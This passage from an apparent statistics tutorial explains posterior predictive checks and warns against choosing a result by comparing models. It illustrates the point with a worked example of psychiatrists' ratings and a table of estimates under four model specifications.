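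*Posterior predictive checks* help analysts find mistakes in the model itself. The analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one on features that matter, such as the number of top scores or the spread of each rater's scores. Rater C's boundary scores were nearly all 2, but a linear model with the same residual variance for every psychiatrist would simulate much more varied ones. The analyst would then know to let the residual variance differ between raters. These checks can't reveal a bias that all raters share, because the simulated scores contain it too.

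Checking and comparing models can also become a way to choose a result. Dubois and colleagues recommend fitting several models, keeping the one that predicts best, and then checking whether its credible interval excludes zero. That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of model. An analyst can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which terms to keep regardless of fit, and by reporting the results of the alternative models.

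For the worked example, a report of several specifications might look like this, with the variances again treated as known once estimated:

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, flat prior (planned) | 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
| Full model, sceptical prior | 0.29 | −0.09 to 0.68 |
| Full model, least favourable rater excluded | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| No rater term | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.65 |

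Two of the four intervals exclude zero, but that count is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The last analysis ignores a source of variation known to be large, and the third depends on whether there was a good reason to exclude the rater. The table shows that the evidence for a preference depends on whether that variation is modeled and whether the rater is excluded, which readers could not have learned from either interval alone.
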